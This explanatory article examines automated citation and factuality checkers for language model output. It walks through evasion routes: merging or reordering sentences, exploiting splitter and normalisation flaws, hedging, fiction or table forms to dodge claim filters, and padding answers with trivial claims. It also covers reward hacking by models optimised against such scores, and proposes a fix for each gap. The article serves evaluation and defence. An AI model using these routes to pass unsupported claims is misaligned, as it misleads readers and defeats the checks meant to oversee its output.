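# How Automated Citation and Factuality Checkers for Language Model Output Are Evaded, and How the Gaps Are Closed

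## How a checker works and what counts as evading it

An automated citation or factuality checker is a program that compares text from a language model with sources, then accepts, flags or blocks the text depending on whether the sources support it. Researchers use such checkers to score models, and developers can place one between a model and its readers. Checkers are useful because language models often cite sources that do not support what they write. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), human evaluators examined four commercial search engines that write their own answers. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence beside them.

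People can do this work, but it is slow and expensive. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid annotators about $4 for each short biography they verified. A program is far cheaper, but it catches only the breaches its components can recognise. Text evades a checker when it passes despite breaking the rule the checker exists to enforce.

An invented case makes the parts easier to follow. A user asks a search assistant about a bridge and receives four sentences.

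| Sentence in the answer | Citation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1931. | County archive page | The page gives the date |
| It crosses the River Tamm. | County archive page | The page names the river |
| Its main span is 214 metres long. | Engineering register | The register gives the length |
| It has never closed for repairs. | None | No available page covers closures |

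Suppose the rule requires every factual claim to have a source that supports it. The repairs sentence breaks this rule, so a working checker should not let the answer through as it stands.

### From answer to verdict

The sentence splitter first cuts the answer into units. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically and uses single sentences as its units. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, an extractor that also starts from single sentences but joins any fragment of fewer than five characters to the sentence after it. The splitter divides the bridge answer into four units without trouble.

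Next, a claim filter picks out the units that need support, largely because retrieval and verification are expensive at scale, as *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) points out. Designers disagree about which units to keep. Liu and colleagues required a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", and exempted little beyond a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) drops advice, fiction and opinion, because a metric that extracts everything penalises a model for a harmless simile. Claimify's filter can keep a sentence whole, trim it to its verifiable part, or discard it. A later step also discards any sentence whose ambiguity the context cannot resolve, even if part of it is clear and checkable. Anything removed at this stage is never checked against a source, so claim filter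 errors matter a great deal for evasion.

Decomposition breaks the remaining sentences into smaller claims. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues collected, sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. A single verdict on such a sentence hides the mixture. But splitting also removes context. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), splitting a sentence about Albert Einstein produces the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921"; the pipeline flags the pronoun and replaces it with his name. The "it" in the repairs sentence also has to be replaced, because a checker can't search for evidence without knowing what the word refers to.

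It is hard to decide how much context to restore to a claim. With too little, a claim can be matched to the wrong evidence and still pass. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence calling a man named Miller the architect of an immigration policy. If it is reduced to "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about a different Miller who designs buildings supports it. Too much context changes the claim being checked. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, show "He was a director" turning into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", so the verdict depends on the decade. When they kept a set of biographies fixed and varied only how claims were split, given context and judged, the average score ranged from 33.0% to 61.5%.

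The checker then gets evidence in one of two common ways. With retrieval, it runs a new search for each claim, either in Wikipedia or, in VeriScore's case, on Google, using up to ten results. With citation lookup, it opens the pages that the answer cites, which requires matching each link to the text it is meant to support. The parser in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), written for research reports, applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which matches how models tend to cite. The repairs sentence has no citation, so a retrieval checker can search for closure records, but a lookup checker has no link to open and needs a separate rule for missing citations.

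The support judge receives a claim and its evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The usual standard, "attributable to identified sources", comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). Liu and colleagues phrase it as whether an ordinary listener would agree with the statement if "According to the cited webpages" were put in front of it. ALCE uses an entailment model, a classifier trained to tell whether one text follows from another. Many newer checkers instead prompt a general language model, sometimes with detailed instructions. For example, the judge in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which covers clinical answers, must treat the quoted guideline as the only evidence and the user's question only as context. When two verdicts seem equally justified, it must choose the one that gives the claim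 less credit.

The verdict for the repairs sentence is "not supported" because the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. Most unsupported claims are like this. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and left the rest undecided. Their checker therefore merges contradicted and undecided claims into one "unsupported" class.

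Finally, the program combines the verdicts and decides whether to pass the answer, flag a sentence for the reader, block it entirely, or try to repair it by deleting a claim or finding a source for it. Repair can improve the form of an answer more than its substance. In *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a contest entry that generates fact-checking articles, rule-based recovery of citations helped raise citation precision and recall. But the entry's entailment score, which the team links to reproducing a reference article's reasoning, barely changed from the baseline.

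### Four separate questions

Checking whether a claim is properly sourced involves at least four questions: does the cited source exist, did the system consult it, does it support the claim, and is the claim true? Answering one does not settle the others, and much confusion about what checkers achieve comes from treating them as the same question.

Whether a cited page exists is the easiest thing to check. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a link passes if the server returns a success code, with no model involved. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research queries, and for 12 of them more than 94% of the links worked. For the frontier models, over 80% of the citations also led to a page on the right topic. Yet the cited page supported the specific facts in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5 Mini had the widest gap, with 99.3%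 of its links working but only 38.9% of its factual checks passed.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found the same split in biomedical answers. Of 3,342 citations from DeepSeek-V4 that pointed to real records, one judge model rated 41.2% as supporting the claim, 45.8% as partly supporting it and 13.1% as citing the wrong paper. A second judge rated 7.6% as citing the wrong paper. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some support in the body of the papers. Even so, a resolvable identifier is weak evidence that the cited paper supports the claim.

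The finished text cannot show whether the system consulted the source it cites. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. A model can write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a retrieved page that agrees, and the result looks identical to a faithful citation. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. A log can show that the system retrieved a document, but showing that the document affected the answer takes an experiment, such as changing the document and seeing whether the answer changes too. *CiteShade* (2026) treats the possible mismatch between the cited source and the source that produced the answer as something attackers can exploit. *Characterizing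 Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) looks for the reverse problem, claims supported by pages that an agent's search returned but the agent never cited.

A claim can be supported by its source without being true, or true without being supported. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street", which the stories support but which is false in reality. For the reverse case, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer factual questions from memory and attached the best-matching passages afterwards. These answers contained nearly as many of the expected facts as answers written from retrieved passages (38.3% against 40.4%), but their citation recall, the share of sentences that their citations support, was much lower (26.7% against 73.6%).

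If the repairs sentence cited the county archive link, the citation would point to a real, relevant page that the system consulted for the opening date, but the page would not support the claim. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a layered checker whose first layer would pass this sentence by design, because it checks only for an existing, relevant citation and leaves overstatement to later layers. This division is sensible, provided the later layers run.

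### Scores, and the choice between an average and a veto

FActScore introduced the decompose-and-verify scoring that most later checkers use. Min and colleagues credit earlier work that split claims to verify them, and they turned the idea into a score for long text from language models. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, had annotators correct a machine-made list of "atomic facts" (short statements holding one piece of information each), and had other annotators compare every fact with English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity's search-based system 71.5%. Perplexity's citations were a poor guide to reliability, since 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported sentences had one.

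The score is factual precision, the share of an answer's checked claims that the evidence supports. For an answer $y$ with a set of claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$,

$$\text{factual precision}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if not. Min and colleagues state what this takes for granted: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close. Contested history would not. The fraction itself has lasted, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still computes it, with GPT-5 running the steps.

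Two further measures concern the citations, and Liu and colleagues gave them their usual form:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations fully support}}{\text{statements that need a source}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of citations and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their statement. $T_{ps}$ is the number that support part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does. So if two pages each confirm half of a sentence, both count. Using recall and precision together guards against opposite faults. For example, an answer that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

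Each bridge sentence makes one claim, so the scores are easy to calculate by hand. The sources support three of the four claims, so factual precision is 75%. Three of the four sentences have adequate citations, so citation recall is also 75%. Citation precision is 100% because all three citations support their sentences, and the unsupported sentence has no citation to count.

Citation completeness, a weaker measure, gives quite different results. It is the share of claims needing a citation that have one, and the verification prompt in *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) includes it alongside a separate check of citation accuracy. Adding the unhelpful archive link to the repairs sentence changes the numbers as follows.

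| Measure | Answer as written | With the archive link added |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 75% | 75% |
| Citation recall | 75% | 75% |
| Citation precision | 100% | 75% |
| Citation completeness | 75% | 100% |
| Every claim must pass | Fails | Fails |

Papers do not always use the names in the table for the same measures. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, instead define citation recall as the share of a known list of correct citations that a system finds. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports two citation precision scores for the same set of gpt-3.5-turbo results, 39.5% under ALCE's definition and 72.3% under its own. Figures from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match.

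Unlike the other rules in the table, the last one takes an average, which gives the partial credit a researcher needs to rank models. Min and colleagues give the example of two biographies that score 66.7% and 10.0%; an all-or-nothing rule would give both zero. But when the score decides whether an answer is released, an average lets unsupported claims through with supported ones. With a pass mark of 70%, the bridge answer would pass with the repairs sentence still in it. Adding trivial supported claims also raises the average, because the errors become a smaller share of the total.

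*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter rule to sentences, counting a sentence as supported only if every one of its subclaims is. This closes the dilution route, but it also causes more supported text to be rejected as the number of subclaims grows. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently each time, a fully supported text passes 66% of the time when it yields 8 subclaims and 31% of the time when it yields 23. These counts are realistic, since the paper's decomposer produced an average of 8.14 subclaims across its tests, and FActScore's method, run on a model of the same size, produced 22.92.

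### What counts as evasion

Whether text evades a checker depends on the rule the checker is meant to enforce, which may be stricter than what the program tests. The repairs sentence with its archive link complies if an editor only wants every claim to carry a link, but it is an evasion if the editor wants every claim to have support and the program only counts links. An answer can also be useless without being an evasion. Gao and colleagues submitted the top retrieved passage as the whole answer, with a citation to itself, and got almost perfect citation scores. The passage supports itself, so it breaks no citation rule. ALCE catches it with a separate fluency measure, because the text is unnaturally long for an answer.

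Evasions come from three sources. One is a person who wants text to pass, whose methods need not be dishonest. In *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a team writing fact-checking articles for a contest put a reviewer's name in the sentences that carried citations and lost 0.037 on precision and recall, because the cited pages did not contain the name. The team then restricted those sentences to attributions the judge would accept, such as "According to". The penalty was correct, and the change removed an unsupported detail. Someone trying to get a false claim past a checker would use the same process of rewording the text and watching the score.

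Optimising a model against the checker can also lead to evasion, even if no one intends it. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), for example, uses scores of this kind as a training signal. Selecting answers by score has an effect even without training. When Gao and colleagues sampled four answers and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall, average recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8% on one question set. Human raters also found the citations better, so the improvement in that case was real. The danger is reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

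The third source is ordinary error, as when a model invents a detail, the judge misreads a page, and the claim passes. The result for the reader is the same as if someone had planned it, but a person or a training process that finds a weak spot will exploit it repeatedly, whereas chance errors are scattered.

False acceptances, unsupported claims that the checker passes as supported, are the errors to count when the concern is evasion. An overall score can hide them, because wrongly rejected claims offset them. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT with retrieved passages as the judge, most of its mistakes were false acceptances, and it scored InstructGPT's biographies at 47.6%, compared with the human figure of 42.5%. A judge that combined a small LLaMA model with a second statistical test came closer, at 41.1%, even though ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts, because the smaller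 judge's errors ran in both directions and largely cancelled out. Such a judge is good enough for ranking models, but an evader needs only one unsupported claim to pass, and wrongly rejecting a different claim doesn't prevent that.

A checker is unusable if it makes too many false rejections, meaning that it flags or blocks supported claims. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on 100 bibliographic entries, half of them invalid. One model, ERNIE, caught all 50 invalid entries but also rejected 88% of the valid ones. Its overall accuracy was 56%, the best of the group. In the bridge answer, a judge that strict might reject the length of the main span because the register gives it as 702 feet.

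## What a checker's rules leave unchecked: sentence boundaries, punctuation and claim types

Before a checker tests a text, its earlier components split the text into units, clean them and classify them. Developers often publish the rules these components follow, and anyone who reads the rules can work out which unsupported sentences would get through. "It has never closed for repairs" is a good test sentence because rewording it cannot supply the support it lacks.

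### Where a sentence ends

Suppose a checker requires a citation in every sentence. The bridge answer fails because only three of its four sentences have one. A semicolon can join the uncited sentence to a cited one, giving "Its main span is 214 metres long; it has never closed for repairs", followed by the link to the engineering register. The answer now has three sentences, each with a citation, and the checker passes it even though the register gives only the length.

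A checker that also judges support may catch the merged sentence. Google Cloud offers one that compares an answer with reference texts the developer supplies. According to *Check grounding with RAG*, it treats each sentence as a single claim and counts a partly supported claim as unsupported. In an example about the film *Titanic*, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation, although Winslet did star in it. The checker would reject the merged bridge sentence for the same reason, along with the correct span length it contains.

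Checking clauses as well as sentences avoids both problems. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool for peer reviewers that partly does this. When a sentence has several citations, a language model assigns each one the exact words it is meant to support. The merged bridge sentence has only one citation, though. If the model assigns both halves to that citation, the judge can reject the repairs claim, but if it assigns only the first half, the second goes unchecked. A clause-level checker therefore also needs a rule that every clause must belong to a checked span.

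Sentence order can matter as much as punctuation. The tool Ariadne has an agent that writes notes in the style of intelligence analysis, and a citation gate that fails any note containing an uncited claim. According to Ariadne's *Analytic Rigor & Evaluation* (2026), a citation covers everything before it in the same paragraph or bullet point, so the gate flags only text that follows the last citation. The gate would flag the repairs sentence in the bridge answer because it comes last. Moving that sentence ahead of the span sentence would remove the flag without changing any wording.

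The documentation describes this limit. The rule matches how the agent cites, and a stricter one would flag many properly sourced sentences. A second stage closes the gap by using an entailment model to compare the cited text with its source, but it is optional, and a default run checks only coverage.

Full stops inside a sentence cause a different fault. Ariadne's original splitter cut the text at every space that followed a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. Ariadne's design document *Citation-recall coverage hardening* (2026) reports two live runs in which the gate flagged seven claims. One was the tail of a fully cited sentence that the splitter had cut after "i.e.", leaving the tail without a citation.

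That was a false rejection, which a developer soon notices because a good note fails. The same kind of cut can also leave a claim unchecked. The old splitter would cut "It has never, according to Ostrey Engineering Ltd. and the county, closed for repairs." after "Ltd.", leaving the first piece without a main verb and the second without a subject. A claim filter that looks for complete statements could discard both without an error message. Claimify's rule of joining very short fragments to the next sentence would not help, because both pieces are too long.

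To fix its sentence splitting, Ariadne adopted PySBD, which has built-in rules for abbreviations, decimals and titles. According to Ariadne's decision record, *0022, Citation-recall coverage hardening* (2026), PySBD scored 97.92% on a standard set of test cases. The maintainer rejected a hand-written list of abbreviations because it would keep failing on any abbreviation it omitted. The new splitting tests all use properly cited sentences that the gate should pass. A matching set of unsupported sentences with awkward full stops would test for the more dangerous error, which is passing sentences that the gate should fail.

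The other six flagged claims did lack citations. Most summarized evidence cited just above them. Exempting such summaries would have let the notes pass, but the maintainer refused because unsupported conclusions in summaries could then pass too.

### A rule about finished sentences

citeformer, a software library, controls citations while the model is writing. A grammar determines which characters the model can produce next. Under the library's "required" policy, a sentence consists of some text, then a numbered citation marker, then a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. The model cannot finish a sentence without citing something.

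The model could, however, avoid finishing a sentence. citeformer's *ADR-007 — REQUIRED policy lets the model stall in content state* (2026) describes a benchmark the developers ran on Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct, a very small language model. The model continued its first sentence until it reached the limit of 200 tokens (words or parts of words), and the output contained no citation markers. This satisfied the grammar, which required citations only in completed sentences.

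The developers first decided to accept this and document it. They recommended the policy for models of at least 3 billion parameters, which tend to end their sentences, and a looser policy for smaller ones. They reversed the decision the same day. citeformer's *ADR-009 — Bounded content rule closes the REQUIRED progression gap* (2026) limits the text of a sentence to 240 characters, after which the model can produce only the bracket that opens a citation. The limit leaves room for most sentences, since 95% of those in the benchmark prompts had about 180 characters or fewer. A new test sets the limit to 16 characters and confirms that GPT-2, an old, weak model, produces at least one citation.

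The limit fixes the stall but doesn't prevent merging. The four claims in the bridge answer total 126 characters when joined by semicolons, so the whole answer fits in one sentence with one citation. The limit also cuts longer sentences mid-clause and puts the citation at the cut. From such a citation, the reader can learn how long the sentence was but little about which words the source supports.

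The grammar can even make a model cite a source that doesn't support its claim. If the retrieved pages contain nothing about closures, a model that writes the repairs sentence still has to cite one of them before it can end the sentence. citeformer's *Guarantees* concedes this about irrelevant passages in general. The grammar guarantees only that the marker refers to a source the system was given. A separate verification step checks for support by running an entailment model on the finished text, and a developer who skips that step has only enforced the presence of citations.

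### Matching quotations

Quotations look easier to check than paraphrases, because the quoted words either appear in the source or don't. Vaquill, a legal software company, describes its method in *How to Verify an AI's Citations in Code, Not With Another Model*. The program first confirms that the citation number refers to a retrieved passage. It then searches that passage for the quotation and discards the citation if it finds no match.

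A program comparing raw text would treat "the bridge's span" with a straight apostrophe and the same phrase with a curly one as different, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, gives the two apostrophes separate numbers. Normalisation converts such variants to a common form before the comparison. Vaquill first applies NFKC, a standard Unicode conversion that replaces special forms of characters with ordinary ones. It then standardises curly quotation marks and unusual dashes, reduces every run of spaces to one, and changes everything to lower case.

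A checker needs to normalise text enough to accept genuine quotations, but not so much that it accepts false ones. Vaquill warns against removing common words, reducing words to their stems or accepting synonyms. Many standard lists of common words include "not", so removing them can make a quotation match a source that states the opposite.

| Normalisation | Text in the source | Quotation in the answer | Result |
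|---|---|---|---|
| None | The bridge’s span (curly apostrophe) | The bridge's span (straight apostrophe) | Genuine quotation rejected |
| Apostrophes converted | The same | The same | Genuine quotation accepted |
| NFKC | 10² crossings a day | 102 crossings a day | False quotation accepted |
| Common words removed | The bridge has closed for repairs | The bridge has not closed for repairs | False quotation accepted |

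The NFKC conversion in the table turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so "10²" becomes "102". This contradicts Vaquill's claim that its conversions change typography and leave meaning alone, although the claim is nearly always true of prose. A safer checker would compare numbers, exponents and units before normalising them.

An exact quotation can also mislead. Suppose a page in the county archive stated that the bridge "has never closed for repairs, apart from six weeks in 1962". A quotation of the first five words would pass a text search but omit the exception. The code in Vaquill's article, a simplified version of the company's own, also sets no minimum length, so "the bridge" would count as a verified quotation on almost any page about the bridge. Requiring whole sentences from the source prevents most short or truncated quotations, and the support judge should then see the text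 on either side.

Vaquill sends some claims to a language model, which can detect changes in meaning that string matching misses. To save money, the published code first skips any claim whose wording is close enough to the source. It then sends every remaining claim that contains a digit to the model. If the register gives the span as 214 metres and the answer gives 241, the two sentences are almost identical, so the code could skip the claim before it reaches the digit rule. Whether this happens depends on the similarity threshold, which the article does not give. Testing for digits first, or skipping only exact matches, would remove the risk.

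If a model puts invented words in a block quotation and the match fails, Vaquill's program removes the quotation formatting but leaves the words as ordinary prose, so the reader still sees them. For an extracted answer, however, the program withdraws the whole answer if a failed quotation remains in the text. citeformer has a related gap. Its *§10 Contracts* specifies that the "quotes only" policy requires a citation only for text in quotation marks, so deleting the marks removes the requirement.

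### Text that does not count as a claim

Every checker has to skip some text. Google Cloud's service labels each sentence by whether it needs checking, and its technical reference, *Method*, confirms that the service doesn't check sentences with a negative label. That is sensible for a sentence like "Here is what I found", but a factual sentence labeled negative by mistake would also go unchecked.

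Some forms of writing are more likely than others to get an exemption. The repairs claim fits into most of them.

| Form | The repairs claim in that form | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Has it ever closed for repairs? Never." | Join the question to its answer before classifying either |
| Heading | "The bridge that has never closed" | Check headings like other text |
| Table cell | "None", in a row labelled "Closures for repairs" | Rebuild a sentence from the row and column labels |
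| Opinion | "Its best feature is that it has never closed for repairs" | Separate the fact from the evaluation and check the fact |
| Hedge | "It has probably never closed for repairs" | Require evidence for "probably" |
| Fiction | "The keeper told visitors that it had never closed for repairs" | Check statements about real people, places and laws |

VeriScore, a metric from Song and colleagues, checks only verifiable claims, which can exempt most of a text from checking. They define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state with enough detail to identify it in the real world. In text from GPT-4, their extractor found an average of 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories. The stories averaged 34 sentences, so it found about one claim per story, which is the right result for pure fiction.

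In *WILDCLAIMS*, Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) studied 3,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. Using VeriScore's extractor, they found at least one claim worth checking in 57.7% of the replies to creative writing requests. One user asked for a fake lawsuit set in Ontario, and the reply relied on a "Torture Act" that does not exist. A filter that exempted the whole reply as fiction would leave the invented law unchecked, and a reader could easily take it for a real one.

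Hedges are harder to handle, because a cautious claim does need less evidence than a firm one. RefVerifier, the tool from Mocan and colleagues, searches each sentence for phrases such as "suggests" and "may indicate". If it finds one, it relaxes the criteria for its verdict to avoid penalising authors for being careful. The search uses fixed text patterns, so it can detect a hedge but not determine which claim the hedge qualifies. In "The register suggests a span of 214 metres, and the bridge has never closed for repairs", the hedge applies only to the length, but the tool could apply the relaxed criteria to the repairs claim as well.

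RefVerifier shows little sign of being too lenient in ordinary use. In a test on eight manuscripts, it was stricter than a human annotator in most of their disagreements. For 25 of 118 claims, it chose "partially supported" where the annotator chose "supported". But the people who wrote those manuscripts were not trying to evade it. A better rule would have the checker attach each hedge to its own clause and judge whether the evidence justifies that degree of confidence.

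RefVerifier also checks only sentences that contain a citation, so it would skip the original repairs sentence. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.990 for "claim detection" is for finding sentences with citations, which is much easier than finding every sentence that needs one.

When Ariadne's gate flags an uncited sentence, a model gets up to two attempts to fix the note. It can attach a citation that the evidence justifies, delete the sentence, or soften it into a judgement expressed in standard terms of probability. The optional entailment check excludes such judgements, because entailment models are trained on plain factual statements and may misclassify hedged ones. A program checks the wording of the probability terms instead. So a model could change "It has never closed for repairs" to "It has very likely never closed for repairs", and the new sentence would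 not be checked against the evidence. Deletion is the safer default when the evidence contains nothing relevant.

A sentence's wording does not always show whether it makes a checkable claim. Li and colleagues give two examples from tweets about Covid-19 vaccines. "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now" is not checkable, because Phineas and Ferb are cartoon characters. "I'm a nurse and Lindsey Graham got a vaccine before me" might be checkable, because it mentions a real senator and a real event. Their system, ContextClaim, looks up the names in Wikipedia, summarises what it finds, and gives the claim filter both the summary and the sentence.

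This helped in most of the configurations they tested, on tweets and political speeches, but the gain varied with the data and the model. It also depends on Wikipedia covering the subject. If local people call the bridge "the Old Lady", then "The Old Lady has never taken a day off" restates the repairs claim, but a filter without the nickname would probably classify it as a joke. When the lookup finds nothing, the filter should send the sentence on for checking.

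Two filters for identifying claims worth checking can disagree widely, even on the same text and with the same model. Joko and colleagues ran two published filters on 121,905 claims, using GPT-4.1 for both. One was a simple prompt based on early crowdsourcing work, and the other was a prompt that its designers had optimised for the task. They report the share of claims that both filters selected and the share that at least one selected, from which the rate of agreement can be calculated.

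| Source of the claims | Both selected | Neither selected | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore's extractor | 51.0% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 51% |
| A simpler extractor | 32.9% | 30.4% | 63.3% | 44% |

The last column shows how often the methods would agree if each picked claims at random at its actual rate. For VeriScore's claims, the real agreement is only about eight percentage points higher. For roughly two claims in five, the choice of prompt determines whether the claim is picked.

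For evasion, the number of claims each method misses matters most. Human annotators labelled 100 claims from each extractor. On the VeriScore set, the simple prompt found 90.6% of the claims that people considered worth checking, and the optimised prompt found 50.0%. Checking every claim that either method selects finds 93.8%, with no loss of precision compared with the simple prompt (76.9% against 76.3%). The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so part of the disagreement comes from the concept of check-worthiness. A strict checker can avoid the concept by checking every sentence that could be false, whether or not anyone would care.

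### When the writer labels its own claims

In some systems, the model that writes the text also classifies its claims. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. While drafting, the writing model tags each factual claim with its evidence, such as a line in the experiment log or an entry in the bibliography. A verifier then applies a different test to each type of claim. It compares numbers with the log and citations with the abstract of the cited paper, and it looks for overlapping text when the claim describes a method.

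This makes claims much easier to trace, because the verifier does not have to guess where the evidence is. It also lets the writer control what the verifier tests. If a writing model tagged the span length but left the repairs sentence untagged as general description, a verifier that worked only from tags would not check the repairs sentence. ScientistOne partly guards against this by dropping any claim that the writer marks as unsourced or tags incorrectly, but this works only if the writer identifies the sentence as a claim.

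Across 15 papers, the verifier extracted 639 numerical claims and matched 627 of them (98.1%) to the log. Meng and colleagues found that most of the 12 failures were extraction errors. The verifier was weaker on qualitative claims. It did not fully catch exaggerations such as "near-optimal" in some of the papers that an automated reviewer rejected. One paper also described a solver guided by a language model, but the submitted code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one.

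The verifier also accepts any number within 5% of the logged value, to allow for rounding. A report could therefore give a bridge's 214-metre span as 224 metres and still pass. Requiring the figure to match the logged value at the precision the writer chose would still allow rounding but catch this error.

ScientistOne performed better than the four other research systems in the same audit, so self-labelling has not made it unreliable. The sensible repair is to keep the tags as pointers to evidence but stop letting the writer decide what counts as a claim. A separate filter reads the finished text without the tags and treats anything it cannot confidently classify as a claim that needs support.

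### How the errors add up

An unsupported claim gets through if any one stage fails to stop it from being lost or wrongly accepted. Suppose the splitter misses 2% of unsupported claims, the filter wrongly exempts 10% of those that remain, and the judge wrongly accepts 15% of those it sees. These rates are invented, but none is extravagant. The share that survives is

$$1 - (0.98 \times 0.90 \times 0.85) \approx 0.25.$$

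A quarter of unsupported claims pass, although the worst component catches 85% of what reaches it. Someone who can try again does better. If five rewordings of the same claim each have an independent 25% chance, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76.$$

The next table shows what would happen if one component became perfect and the others stayed the same.

| Checker | One attempt passes | At least one of five passes |
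|---|---|---|
| As above | 25.0% | 76.3% |
| Perfect splitter | 23.5% | 73.8% |
| Perfect filter | 16.7% | 59.9% |
| Perfect judge | 11.8% | 46.6% |

At these rates, improving the judge helps most, but even a perfect judge would miss nearly 12% of unsupported claims, because earlier stages drop them before they reach it. If the filter missed half of the unsupported claims, as the optimised prompt in WildClaims missed half of the claims worth checking, 58% would survive a single attempt, and the filter should be improved first.

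The figures for five attempts assume that each attempt passes or fails independently of the others. An average of 25% could mean that every wording has a one-in-four chance of passing, or that a quarter of claims always pass and the rest never do. In the second case, trying five wordings of a claim works no better than trying one. Real checkers probably lie between these extremes, since rewordings share the same content and the same judge. An adaptive attacker could also exceed 76% by aiming one version at the splitter, another at the filter and a third at the judge.

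Developers can measure this by submitting several rewordings of each unsupported claim and recording whether any of them passes. They should also count each automatic rewrite in their own repair loops as an attempt. At the invented rates, and if attempts are independent, an unsupported claim has a 58% chance of passing at least once across a draft and two automatic rewrites.

Most of the gaps described here were found by reading rules and code. A few appeared by accident in live runs, including the model that never finished its sentence and the cited sentence that was split at "i.e.", and were reported by developers examining their own software. This evidence shows that an unsupported sentence can pass, but measuring how often people or models exploit such gaps requires counts from real answers, which design documents don't contain.

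## Tests of scores that count claims: padding, repetition and misleading order

A score that counts supported claims can mislead even if the support judge checks every claim and makes no mistakes. Factual precision is the fraction of an answer's claims that are supported, and the writer of the answer decides how many claims to include.

Suppose the writer of the bridge answer, which scores 75%, replaces "It crosses the River Tamm" with five sentences: "It is a bridge. It crosses a river. It crosses the River Tamm. The River Tamm runs beneath it. It goes over the River Tamm." The county archive page supports all five. The sources now support seven of the eight claims, so the score rises to 87.5%, although the reader learns nothing new and the unsupported claim about repairs is still there.

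If an answer has $s$ supported claims and $u$ unsupported ones, adding $k$ more supported claims gives

$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{s+k}{s+k+u}.$$

An answer with one unsupported claim needs 19 supported claims to score 95%, which is 16 more than the original bridge answer has. To score 99%, it needs 99 supported claims, or 96 more than the original. No amount of padding raises the score to 100%, so padding does not work against a rule that every claim must pass.

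### Models trained to pad

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well padding works on FActScore and similar checkers. A model's output about the French footballer Adil Rami scored 81.5% when they asked for a biography in the usual way, and 100% when they asked for obvious facts, repeated in different words.

To test more than a single answer, Jiang and colleagues wrote a few sample biographies in two styles. The trivial style consists of statements that are true of anyone, such as that the person exists. The repetitive style restates one easy fact many times. They had a language model, Mistral 7B Instruct, produce more text in each style, then fine-tuned Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 on that text. The table gives the scores for biographies of 112 people in the test set. The last column shows the scores with Core, their proposed filter, added.

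| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2's text scored 28 points higher than Mistral's real biographies but gave the reader no information. Repetition did not work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce a true fact before it can repeat it. Across all the checkers and subjects in the study, Mistral's padded text scored between 76% and 89%, so the perfect score for Rami was not typical. Padding also raises scores little where ordinary answers already score well. On medical questions, trivial text scored 83.6% and ordinary answers 83.4%.

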